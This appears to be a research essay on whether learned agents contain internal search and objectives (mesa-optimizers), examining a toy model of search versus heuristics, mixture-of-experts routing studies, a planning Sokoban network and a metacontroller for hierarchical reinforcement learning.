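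The example is still a good one because almost everything the grandchildren agent does passes through one search with one criterion, so that criterion predicts most of its behavior. If an agent had 300 branches that called planners with 300 different goals, no single criterion would predict much. Both agents contain optimizers, but calling the whole agent an optimizer helps us predict much of its behavior only in the case of the grandchildren agent.

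There is also some reason to doubt Hubinger's view that a fixed switch is easy to understand. Another comment gave the example of ants, which may or may not search individually but do search as a group by following simple patterns of behavior. In some conditions, the same patterns trap them in a "death spiral", where they follow one another in a circle. This would be hard to predict from the behavior of a single ant. Similarly, a short list of rules can be easy to read and still produce surprising results when it runs in a loop.

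### Competing with systems that search

Barnett also claimed that switch-case agents could compete with agents that search. Hubinger doubted this. He thought that a system probably needs optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain. The withdrawn comment raised a similar doubt, that if bundles of heuristics work just as well in complex environments, it is unclear why humans evolved to search. Both doubts are strongest against an agent with no search at all. The subroutines of Barnett's agent can do the searching, so the question is whether its controller needs to search too.

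The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, introduced earlier, gives us a way to think about this. In that model, the amount of run-time search that gives each situation the most optimization in total is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As before, $P$ is the training budget in bits, $N$ is the number of different situations, and $f(x)$ is how much of that budget is needed to make $x$ bits of search possible.

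Suppose that $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$, so that each extra bit of search costs more than the last. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 - 20x/N = 0$, or $x^* = N/20$:

| Situations ($N$) | Best amount of search ($x^*$) | Total bits per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Search adds only 1% to the total with 20 situations, so a model made of heuristics would do almost as well. With 200 situations, search doubles the total, and training should use its whole budget to produce the searcher.

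In their model, Hubinger and colleagues assume that a searcher takes the same effort to train however varied the environment is, because search is a general algorithm. They accept that this is only roughly true. They also admit that $N$ is vague, since two situations may share their broad features and differ only in the details. Yet their formula divides the training effort by $N$ because they assume that every situation requires a completely distinct policy.

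Reusable modules break this assumption. Hubinger and colleagues do not apply their formula to modules, so what follows is an extension of their model and not one of their results. Suppose that 20 modules can handle all 100 situations, with one module for each situation. Improving a module now helps in every situation that uses it, so training has to divide its effort among 20 modules instead of 100 policies. It must also teach the controller which module each situation needs. Choosing one module out of 20 takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits, or about 432 bits for all 100 situations if the controller has to memorize each one separately. Even if we count those bits purely as a cost, each situation receives

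$$\frac{1000 - 432 - 10x^2}{20} + x.$$

The best amount of search falls from 5 bits to 1, and the total rises from 12.5 bits to about 28.9. A module could also perform that one bit of search. On these numbers, Barnett is right, because a controller that only recognizes situations does very well if it has good modules.

The result changes if each situation needs a sequence of six modules. Specifying a sequence takes about 26 bits, so memorizing one for each of the 100 situations would take almost 2,600 bits, far more than the training budget. The controller would then need rules that apply across many situations, such as "drive whenever the robot is holding a parcel", or it would need to work out each sequence when the situation arises. If no such rules exist, training again favors search, this time in the controller. Modules also help less when none of them fits a new situation.

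### How an expert router works

Mixture-of-experts language models select modules on a far larger scale. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the top ten models with disclosed architectures on one public leaderboard all used this design.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a series of layers. At every layer, a list of numbers called the hidden state represents the token in its context. In an ordinary model, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with many networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. This lets engineers build a much larger model without a matching increase in computation per token.

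A small learned router chooses the experts. If $x$ is the token's hidden state, the router works in three steps:

1. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, $s = Wx$, which gives one score for each expert. Some routers also add a constant to each score.
2. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call this set $S$.
3. It turns their scores into gating weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output $y$ is the weighted sum of what those experts produce:

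$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x).$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that several of the studies below examine, has 48 layers with 128 experts each. Every layer runs 8 of its experts for each token, which adds up to 384 expert runs per token. Each layer has more than a trillion possible sets of 8 experts.

Without some correction, training tends to settle on a few favorite experts and leave the others undertrained. Designers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty for uneven use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyze a simplified version. For $T$ tokens and $E$ experts, it is

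$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(W x_t) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\rVert^2,$$

which compares each expert's average share of the routing with an equal share. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this penalty pushes the router to disregard whatever the hidden states have in common, and they find signs of the effect in a model trained with such a penalty.

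Load balancing shapes the router alongside each expert's suitability for a token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, point out that a small batch of training text may cover only a few subjects. If the load-balancing penalty forces the router to spread that batch over all the experts, the router has to split up tokens on the same subject.

### What routers respond to

Recent studies mostly find that "expert" modules don't specialize in subjects such as medicine or law, despite their name. The studies disagree about how much routing depends on the word being processed.

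Routing carries a lot of information about words. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to reconstruct text using only a list of the experts that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had used. Given one token's experts across all 24 layers, a small network identified the token 63.1% of the time. A larger network that used the experts for a whole 32-token passage recovered 91.2% of tokens.

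But Ye and colleagues found that word identity has little influence on routing in the middle of a model. A router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so they could split each hidden state exactly into a part that affects the routing scores and a part that cannot. They grouped tokens by each part across the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and drew ten tokens from each group. When they grouped by the part that cannot affect routing, the ten tokens were mostly one word repeated, with 1.1 different tokens on average. When they grouped by the part that does, the average was 4.3, and the tokens often had related meanings in several languages.

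These results are compatible because Nuriyev and Kulp combined all layers' routing choices, while Ye and colleagues found that word identity matters more for routing in the earliest and last layers. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* gives an example of the same pattern. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" used many of the same experts in an everyday sentence as in a programming context, but the two uses shared fewer experts in later layers.

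Context affects which experts a router selects. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of sentences that contain the same word. The sentences shared fewer experts when the word had a different sense in each, and the difference was statistically significant in every model tested. Ye and colleagues found that a colon takes different paths through the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B when it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes, or marks a type in Python code.

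In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) held the token fixed by comparing the experts that Qwen models used to produce the end-of-response marker, which is the same after every answer. When responses were matched by how similar their routing was, over 95% of the closest matches answered the same problem. In gpt-oss, routing at the start of the final answer separated low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings with less than 1% error.

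A question's subject affects routing less than the name "expert" implies. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted exam questions into nine areas, such as physics, law and the humanities, and listed the most heavily used experts for each area in three models. The overlap between two areas, measured as the number of listed experts they share divided by the number listed for either, averaged about 0.87. A "standing committee" of the same experts received most of the routing weight whatever the subject. The high overlap may partly reflect the question format, because the researchers generally recorded routing only at the last token of each multiple-choice question.

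Other evidence also suggests that routing doesn't follow subject matter closely. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared the experts activated by solutions that different language models had written to the same competition problems. Two models' solutions to one problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to two different problems.

The experts are not specialists in the ordinary sense either. Lasy and colleagues identified the 20 text features that best predicted the use of each expert in gpt-oss-20b. On average, an expert's features fell into about 11 unrelated groups, compared with one for a single specialty and about 17 for random assignment. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. By contrast, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in deep layers perform narrow operations, such as closing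 a bracket in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The first finding concerns which tokens reach an expert, and the second concerns what the expert adds to the output. Both can hold, since an expert can close brackets in texts about any subject.

### Choosing experts without comparing results

A router picks the experts with the highest scores, but those scores do not come from testing what each expert would do. Unselected experts never run. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, show that training has the same limitation. If $C$ is the model's error in predicting the next token, the effect on $C$ of a small change in expert $j$'s score is

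$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j \, \nabla_y C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - y\big) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training raises a selected expert's score if moving the layer's output toward that expert's output would reduce the error. The prediction error provides no signal about unselected experts. Load balancing can cause neglected experts to run more often, but it does not measure whether they would have done better on a given token.

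Yoon and colleagues tested how good the resulting choices are, using correct solutions to mathematics problems. At one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they replaced the router's choice for a token with each of 32 alternative sets of eight experts, and checked which of the 33 sets gave the highest probability to the token that came next. On easy tokens, the router's own choice was best 51.9% of the time, but nearly every set did well. On the hardest 7% of tokens, its choice was best only 0.8% of the time, while a random pick from the 33 would be best about 3% of the time. The best alternative raised the probability of the correct token from 40.2% to 60.6% on average.

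All the alternatives came from the 32 experts that the router had already scored highest, so this doesn't show that routers are worse than chance overall. But it is evidence against the most natural candidate for a router's behavioral objective, choosing the experts that best predict the next token. That description fits well only where the choice hardly matters. Retraining just the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model, changed performance on competition mathematics, so at least some of the poor choices came from the router's learned weights and not from a lack of capable experts.

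A router fails most of the tests set out earlier for a controller. It doesn't predict what its choices would lead to, it has no objective stored apart from its scoring weights, and extra time would not improve its choice. It partly passes one test, because its choices have effects beyond their own layer. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the hidden state that cannot affect routing at one layer best predicts the main expert at the next, with 65–75% accuracy. The experts at each layer therefore influence the next router's choice, but this isn't evidence that the sequence of choices steers toward any particular result.

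We can learn very little about whether a controller is pursuing a goal from how many modules it manages or how finely it responds to context. The lander has only three rules but clearly appears to have a goal, while a router has over a trillion options at each layer and doesn't appear to have one.

We also can't tell whether a language model searches from the fact that its router doesn't. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) labeled each step of a model's written reasoning as one of six activities, including planning, calculating and checking earlier work. They then predicted the activity from one router's 128 scores for a single token. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they reached 0.608, compared with 0.096 for always guessing the most common activity. The full hidden state at the best layer gave 0.658. Since the router's scores are a simple function of the hidden state,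 the rest of the network must have computed most of what distinguishes planning from checking before the router acts.

The choice of experts still affects the reasoning. In four models, the same researchers changed the scores of experts associated with particular activities, for example by ranking planning-related experts last so that they would not run. Responses became shorter by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. The same change to an equal number of random experts made responses longer in 14 of 16 cases. The researchers caution that this does not establish what any single expert controls. In Barnett's agent, the route planner is a separate, identifiable module. If a reasoning model searches, the search may instead be spread over many layers and tokens, with routers selecting the experts that carry out each part.

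## A Sokoban network that plans its moves

Several groups of researchers have examined a small neural network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban and have found something close to search inside it. The network chooses among four moves and has no modules to call. But like a controller whose modules act on the world, it gets one attempt and can't undo some of its moves.

### The game and the network

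A Sokoban player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can't push two boxes at once or pull a box, so a box in a corner is stuck there permanently. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. The version that later researchers studied most, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square of the board. The layers update these grids with kernels, small tables of learned weights that combine a square's numbers with those of its neighbors. The network also keeps its grids from one move to the next, so it can continue an earlier computation.

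Nobody built a planner into the network. Its training was model-free, meaning it had no simulator for trying out moves. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Training also used a second output of the network, the critic, which estimates future reward but doesn't choose moves.

### Extra time before the first move

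The first sign of planning was that the network plays better with extra time, which researchers can provide by showing it the same board repeatedly and ignoring its moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the network had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

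The network also gains time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle, returning to where it started without touching a box, even though every step loses 0.1 points. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and giving the network six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early ones. The researchers also retrained the network with an option to stand still at a smaller penalty. It then replaced many of the circling steps with standing still, which suggests that the circling was mostly a way to delay.

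This evidence is only behavioral. *Pacing outside the box: RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban*, a 2024 post from the same research group, FAR.AI, already called the network a clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer. A commenter asked how the researchers knew that the network used the time to search rather than to extract more complicated features from the current board, as a deeper network without memory would. Extra time would help in both cases, so the test can't distinguish between them.

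### Reading and changing the plan

Answering the commenter requires looking inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that to plan, a system has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. They trained their own DRC(3,3) network and fitted probes to it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off each square, if it ever would, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square.

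Each probe used only a single square's 32 numbers and had just 160 weights, so the probes almost certainly weren't solving the puzzle themselves. Probes given only the board did far worse. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate as the network got more thinking time. This partly answers the commenter, because the extra computation improved a forecast of later moves.

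But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Bush and colleagues therefore built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then edited its internal numbers, using the patterns the probes had learned, to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. They counted a success when the network solved the level by the long route:

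| Route edited | Success in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Player's | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| Box's | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

The stored plans therefore affect what the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in their 2024 paper, with about 24,000 edits on difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if an edit counted as successful when any of the alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck. Changing the player's planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, although it had worked better than box edits in the handmade levels. One likely reason is that the player's route follows from the boxes' routes, so an edit to the player's route alone contradicts the rest of the plan. In the handmade levels, both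 of the player's routes led to the same boxes.

Evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker at this stage. In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, the network first planned a blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. These look like evaluation, but a network could also revise a forecast without comparing anything. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist based on the study, with separate criteria for predicting several moves ahead and for revising a plan when its route is blocked or inferior.

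*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) adds evidence that recurrent networks build their Sokoban plans over time. A network with four layers had more complete plans at the start of a level than one with two, but the smaller network caught up over the next few moves. It seems to have made up for having fewer layers by continuing the same computation from one move to the next.

### How the network builds a route

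Probes show what a network stores, but not how the network computed it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) works out much of the procedure from the weights. It finds that certain channels, which it calls path channels, each stand for a direction. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the network will push it right. Similar channels hold the player's own moves.

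Let $a_d(q)$ be the number at square $q$ in the box channel for direction $d$, and let $q+d$ be the next square in that direction. Leaving out many details, one update looks like this:

$$a_d(q) \leftarrow F\Big(\alpha\, a_d(q-d) + \beta\, a_d(q+d) + t_d(q) - \gamma \sum_{d' \neq d} a_{d'}(q) + e_d(q)\Big)$$

The function $F$ keeps the result within limits. The other terms each do a separate job:

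- **Starting a route.** The term $e_d(q)$ depends on what is on the board. It is positive near boxes and targets, so routes begin at both.
- **Extending it.** The $\alpha$ term continues a route forward from a box, since a box that moves right onto a square will probably keep going right. The $\beta$ term extends a route backward from a target. The term $t_d(q)$ lets a route turn, but its weights are smaller, so routes go straight where they can.
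- **Pruning it.** At walls and other obstacles, $e_d(q)$ is negative. The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ terms spread negative numbers along a route just as they spread positive ones, so a blocked route fades from the obstacle back.
- **Choosing a direction.** The $\gamma$ term makes the directions at a square suppress one another, until only the strongest is left.

Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty corridor and its target is in column 7. The network must push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the route starts with columns 2 and 6, one update adds columns 3 and 5, and the next adds column 4, which joins the two halves. The player's channels then copy the box's route, shifted to the squares where the player must stand, and a last group of channels selects the next move.

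A box sometimes has to cross the same square twice in different directions. The suppression between directions would erase one of the two pushes, but the network has separate channels for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away. These hold the later push until the network has made the earlier one.

The researchers tested this account by sorting the network's 96 channels into 59 involved in planning and 37 others, then limiting what each group could carry over from earlier steps. Limiting the planning channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the others. The planning group is larger, but limiting only 37 of its channels, chosen at random, still cut the share by 41.3%.

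The pruning is easiest to see in a 20-by-20 level with a dead end. The route growing back from the target reached a fork, went straight because the weights favor straight lines, and hit a wall. Negative numbers spread back to the fork, the route continued along the other branch instead, and its two halves met. When the researchers made the negative numbers near the wall positive, the network tried to extend the route through the wall. Across 512 levels, they made the same edit wherever a route had faded next to a negative square. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

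The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to fix one of its failures. The network had trained only on small boards, and on a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level its routes faded before they could meet. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the routes by 1.2 let the network solve the level. A larger factor could leave it stuck on a wrong route, with numbers elsewhere on the board changing chaotically.

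Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed the same kinds of channels and kernels, so the procedure is not an accident of one training run. The account still doesn't explain, for example, how the network switches between boxes or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

### Search or a set of local rules

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this. They had not found a stored value for each plan, and the levels where thinking time helped were not the ones that took A*, a standard search algorithm, the most work to solve.

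The later findings supply much of what was missing. The researchers compared the network with the usual parts of a search algorithm, roughly as follows:

| Part of a search | Closest match in the network |
|---|---|
| A record of states and plans | Path channels |
| A model of what each move does | Kernels that shift a route by one square |
| A rule for what to explore next | Straight lines before turns |
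| A value for choosing a plan | The strength of a route's numbers |

A skeptic could say that these are only local rules, since each square reacts to its neighbors and no part of the network holds two complete solutions and compares them. FAR.AI's earlier post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that solves mazes with local rules. It marks dead ends and keeps filling back from them until only the connecting path is left, without ever proposing a whole route. The post calls this network technically a learned optimizer, though one with a very limited range of goals.

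Besides eliminating options, the Sokoban network extends a candidate route, abandons it if it fails and tries another. When two routes both work, they compete. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon shut down the other. When the researchers removed the kernels through which the directions compete, both stayed active. The 2024 definition allows partial plans, so this process can reasonably be called search. The rules behind it are local, but a hand-written search program also consists of simple rules applied many times.

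The edit that hid a wall from the network is better evidence for search than the edits that changed its plan. Writing a different plan into the network shows that it follows its plans, but a system that produced one plan by habit would do that too. Hiding the wall changed the information the network uses to reject a route, and the network then chose a different route. The test for search in controllers suggested earlier relies on a similar edit.

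### The claim that a mesa-optimizer exists

The published paper's abstract calls the network's procedure "planning-like" and doesn't mention mesa-optimizers. The preprint's discussion goes further and says that the work presents an agentic mesa-optimizer, which settles whether they exist. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for the same conference, also calls the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but describes what they found as only "sort of a value function".

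Under the 2019 definition, a mesa-optimizer needs an explicitly represented objective as well as a search. The researchers suggest that the objective here is the strength of the numbers in the path channels, because it determines which route the network takes. They argue that this learned value differs from the training reward, since training subtracted 0.1 points per step but the strength of a route doesn't measure its length.

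Their test used a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with its last two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. They concluded that the network values a route that is close to completion, and that it normally picks short routes only because it completes them sooner.

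It would be hard to fault the experiment, but the conclusion about values is less secure.

Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, extends every route one step at a time and returns the first to reach the target. It finds the shortest route without adding up lengths, because all routes grow at the same rate. If someone started it with two partial routes of different lengths, each two squares from completion, it could also return the longer one. The experiment shows that the network doesn't compute length when it chooses a route, but not that its goal differs from that of a system built to find short routes.

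The preference for straight lines also complicates the comparison with the training reward. The player must take extra steps to walk around a box before pushing it in a new direction. A network that favors straight routes therefore avoids some of the steps that the training reward penalized, without representing the penalty. The critic may track route length more directly, since the researchers think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, but the critic doesn't choose the moves.

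The strength of a route counts as an explicit objective only on a loose reading of "explicit". Someone who understands the kernels can work out which routes will win, and can change the result by changing the numbers. That meets the looser standard suggested earlier, but not Demski's middle definition, because the network's objective isn't separate from its model of the world. The same numbers record where a box will go and how strongly the network favors sending it there, and the tendency to send boxes to targets is built into the kernels that start and extend the routes.

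There is therefore a good case that the network meets the search half of the 2019 definition, and a weaker case that it meets the other half. In this network, the same numbers represent both the plan and its score, which may explain why the 2024 attempt to find a separate score for each plan failed.

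## A metacontroller that steers a frozen sequence model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, built a small controller that directs a larger neural network by changing its internal activations. They first trained the larger network to imitate agents with goals, then froze its weights. The frozen network chooses every action. The controller, which the paper calls a metacontroller, sets which target the network heads for and when to switch targets.

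Goals and sequencing are easier to tell apart here than plan and score were in the Sokoban network, because they sit in different networks.

### Why learned options collapse

The system belongs to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which agents learn subroutines and how to choose among them. In the options framework, each subroutine is an option with its own stopping rule. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that options can reduce hundreds of small steps to a handful of decisions. The agent then has fewer combinations to try and can more easily work out which decision led to a reward.

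An agent can also learn an option model, which predicts where an option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. With such models, the agent can compare sequences of options before running any of them. But many agents that use options have no option models, so we can't conclude that a controller searches just because it uses options.

Researchers want agents to discover useful options for themselves, but the options often collapse. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes how options can shrink until each lasts for a single action, or one option can grow until it covers the whole task. In both cases, the agent is back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

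The shrinking is easiest to see in option-critic, a method that trains the options, their stopping rules and the controller together to maximize reward. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) introduced it in *The Option-Critic Architecture* and noticed that this training tends to shorten options over time. They expected this, since single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind, and added a small bonus for letting an option continue.

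Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, show why the stopping rule has so little to offer. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the estimated value of continuing option $o$ in situation $s$. If the option stops, the controller can switch to the best one available, which is worth

$$V(s) = \max_{o'} Q(s, o').$$

A rule that maximizes reward continues option $o$ only when $Q(s,o) > V(s)$. Since $V(s)$ is the value of the best option, $Q(s,o)$ never exceeds it, and the rule always stops.

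They also tested option-critic in a maze of four rooms. As the number of options rose from one to eight, the expected number of steps to the goal fell from 962.5 to 117.4. When they forced every option to stop after one step, the expected number fell almost as much, from 963.2 to 122.5. The extra options helped by making it more likely that at least one had learned a good action for a given state. A typical option had settled on a bad action in about 60% of the maze's states, but with eight options, all eight had done so in only 4% of states. An agent can therefore improve as it gets more modules even if its controller has learned nothing useful about when to switch between them.

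### A model that imitates agents with goals

Kobayashi and colleagues look for subroutines in behavior instead of deriving them from reward. They use two environments where an agent has to visit colored squares in a set order. One is a 7-by-7 grid world where the agent moves one square at a time. In the other, the agent controls a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, by setting the torque at eight joints. The colors, the walls and the agent's starting point move to random places in every episode, and stepping on the wrong color ends the episode.

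| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Colors on the board | 8 | 4 |
| One subgoal | Two colors in a row | One color |
| Subgoals in each training task | 3 | 3 |
| Subgoals in the test task | 6 | 4 |
| Steps allowed | 100 | 500 |

The researchers recorded expert agents performing 16 training tasks in each environment. They then trained a sequence model, the same general kind of network as a language model, to predict the experts' next action and the next observation. The recordings contained no rewards or goal labels.

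Knowing where an expert is going helps a model predict its moves. Linear probes could partly recover the current subgoal from the grid-world model's hidden state, a list of 256 numbers. Their accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% halfway through the model, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Perfect accuracy isn't possible, because an agent heading for red may start with the same moves as one heading for green. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as a run went on.

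The researchers then used a matrix $U$ to change the hidden state $e$ at every step:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue.$$

The change depends on $e$, so one matrix can produce different moves in different places. With the model frozen, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a separate matrix for each subgoal, using labels that gave the expert's subgoal at each moment. Once they inserted a matrix, the model headed for that subgoal until they swapped in another. They call $U$ an internal controller. It is better thought of as a setting for the frozen model, which is the module in this system, because $U$ doesn't choose anything.

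When the researchers applied the matrices in the right order by hand, the model solved the test tasks with a high success rate. These tasks are longer than anything in the recordings, and none of the transitions between subgoals in either test task appears in the training tasks. For example, if we call the four grid-world subgoals A, B, C and D, the test order is A, B, C, D, A, B. The training tasks include A followed by C and A followed by D, but never A followed by B.

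Probes could read the subgoal in every layer from the middle of the model onward, but the matrices worked best near the middle. By the last layers, the model has apparently turned much of the subgoal into a particular move. A researcher who finds a goal in some layer therefore can't assume that the layer is a good place to change it.

### Learning the codes and when to switch

So far, people supplied the subgoal labels and did the switching. The metacontroller learns to do both without labels. It represents each matrix by a code $z$, a list of eight numbers, and has three main parts:

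- An encoder proposes a new code $\tilde z_t$ at every step, drawn at random from a bell curve whose center and width it calculates.
- A switching unit outputs a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the new code to accept.
- A decoder turns the resulting code into a matrix $U_t$.

The code in use at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1 - \beta_t) z_{t-1}.$$

If $\beta_t$ is 0, the old code stays and the model keeps heading for the same square. If $\beta_t$ is 1, the new code replaces the old one.

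The encoder has access to the whole recording during this phase, including what the expert does later. It needs this because the expert's first few steps may not show where it is going. With access to the future, however, the encoder could simply pass along every upcoming move. The training loss discourages this:

$$\sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) \Big].$$

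The first term penalizes poor predictions of the expert's action $a_t$, given the observations $o$ and codes so far. The second penalizes codes that carry a lot of information, by measuring how far the encoder's bell curve departs from a standard one. It also makes a code drawn at random from the standard curve likely to correspond to a real subgoal.

The switching unit receives no information from later in the sequence. After training, its output was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it switched almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals, even though training included no labels for those changes and no penalty for switching too often.

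This worked only when the model stayed frozen. When the researchers trained the model and the metacontroller together, the system usually switched once at the start of a run and never again, collapsing into one option that covered the whole task. The ant model was already pretrained before joint training, so it failed because its weights could change, not because it lacked pretraining.

To check what the codes mean, the researchers saved codes from runs in which the ant had happened to visit a particular color and inserted them into runs on other boards. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23% to 36%, and some ants turned back from another color to get there. In a similar test, inserting a code for one color raised the success rate from 10% to 24% on a transition that was absent from training. These effects are modest, perhaps because the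 codes were drawn at random and some were poor examples of their subgoal.

### Training the choice of codes from reward

The encoder can't direct an agent in a new task, because there is no recording of the future. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore replace it with a new policy and train that policy by reinforcement learning, while everything else stays fixed. They call this internal RL, because the policy's actions are changes inside the frozen model. The system runs in a loop:

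1. The policy reads the frozen model's current hidden state and picks a code.
2. The decoder turns the code into a matrix.
3. The frozen model moves the agent, with that matrix in place, until the switching unit signals a change.
4. The policy reads the new hidden state and picks another code.

The policy is a single recurrent layer, so it can use earlier hidden states but not future ones. It receives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the whole sequence and 0 otherwise.

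Ordinary reinforcement learning on the pretrained model has almost no successes to learn from, because sampling one move at a time completes the sequence about once in a million attempts. By rough comparison, a policy that picked at random from four reliable subgoals would get all six steps of the sequence right once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts in the grid world, and all four right once in 256 with the ant. The real policy's chances are different because its codes are lists of numbers and don't always work.

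Internal RL also makes better use of each success. Suppose the policy picks its $m$-th code by adding random noise $\epsilon_m$ to its usual choice $\mu(s_m)$, where $s_m$ is what it has observed so far. In a simplified analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues, a run with $M$ choices and final reward $R$ changes the policy's weights $\phi$ in the direction

$$R \sum_{m=1}^{M} \epsilon_m \nabla_\phi\, \mu(s_m).$$

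After a success, the policy's usual choices shift toward the ones it just tried. In the grid world, this update is a sum of about six terms, one for each subgoal. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a term for every move, and most moves had little to do with whether the run succeeded.

Kobayashi and colleagues plot success rates over a million episodes but don't give final percentages. They compared five methods, running each 30 times:

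| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal RL | High success rate |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the pretrained model | Failed to learn |
| CompILE | Stayed close to zero |
| Metacontroller trained together with the model | Stayed close to zero |
| Metacontroller that picks a new code at every step | Relatively high at first, but failed to improve |

The ant's scores are relative to the expert's, which completed the sequence in 70% of runs.

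CompILE, an earlier method introduced by Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), also divides recorded behavior into reusable segments. According to *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022), the original version decides how long a skill will last when it selects the skill. The metacontroller can instead respond to what happens along the way. Kobayashi and colleagues had to adapt CompILE to their setting, and their version differs from the metacontroller in several ways, such as reading raw observations instead of the model's hidden state. Internal RL did much better than this version, but the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

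Comparing versions of the metacontroller is more informative, because each version changes less. When a new code was picked at every step, the policy had some early successes but could not build on them, so how long each code stays in use matters for learning as well as for exploration. The researchers caution that such a large advantage may not carry over from these controlled environments to larger models and more realistic tasks.

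### Subgoals in the module, order in the controller

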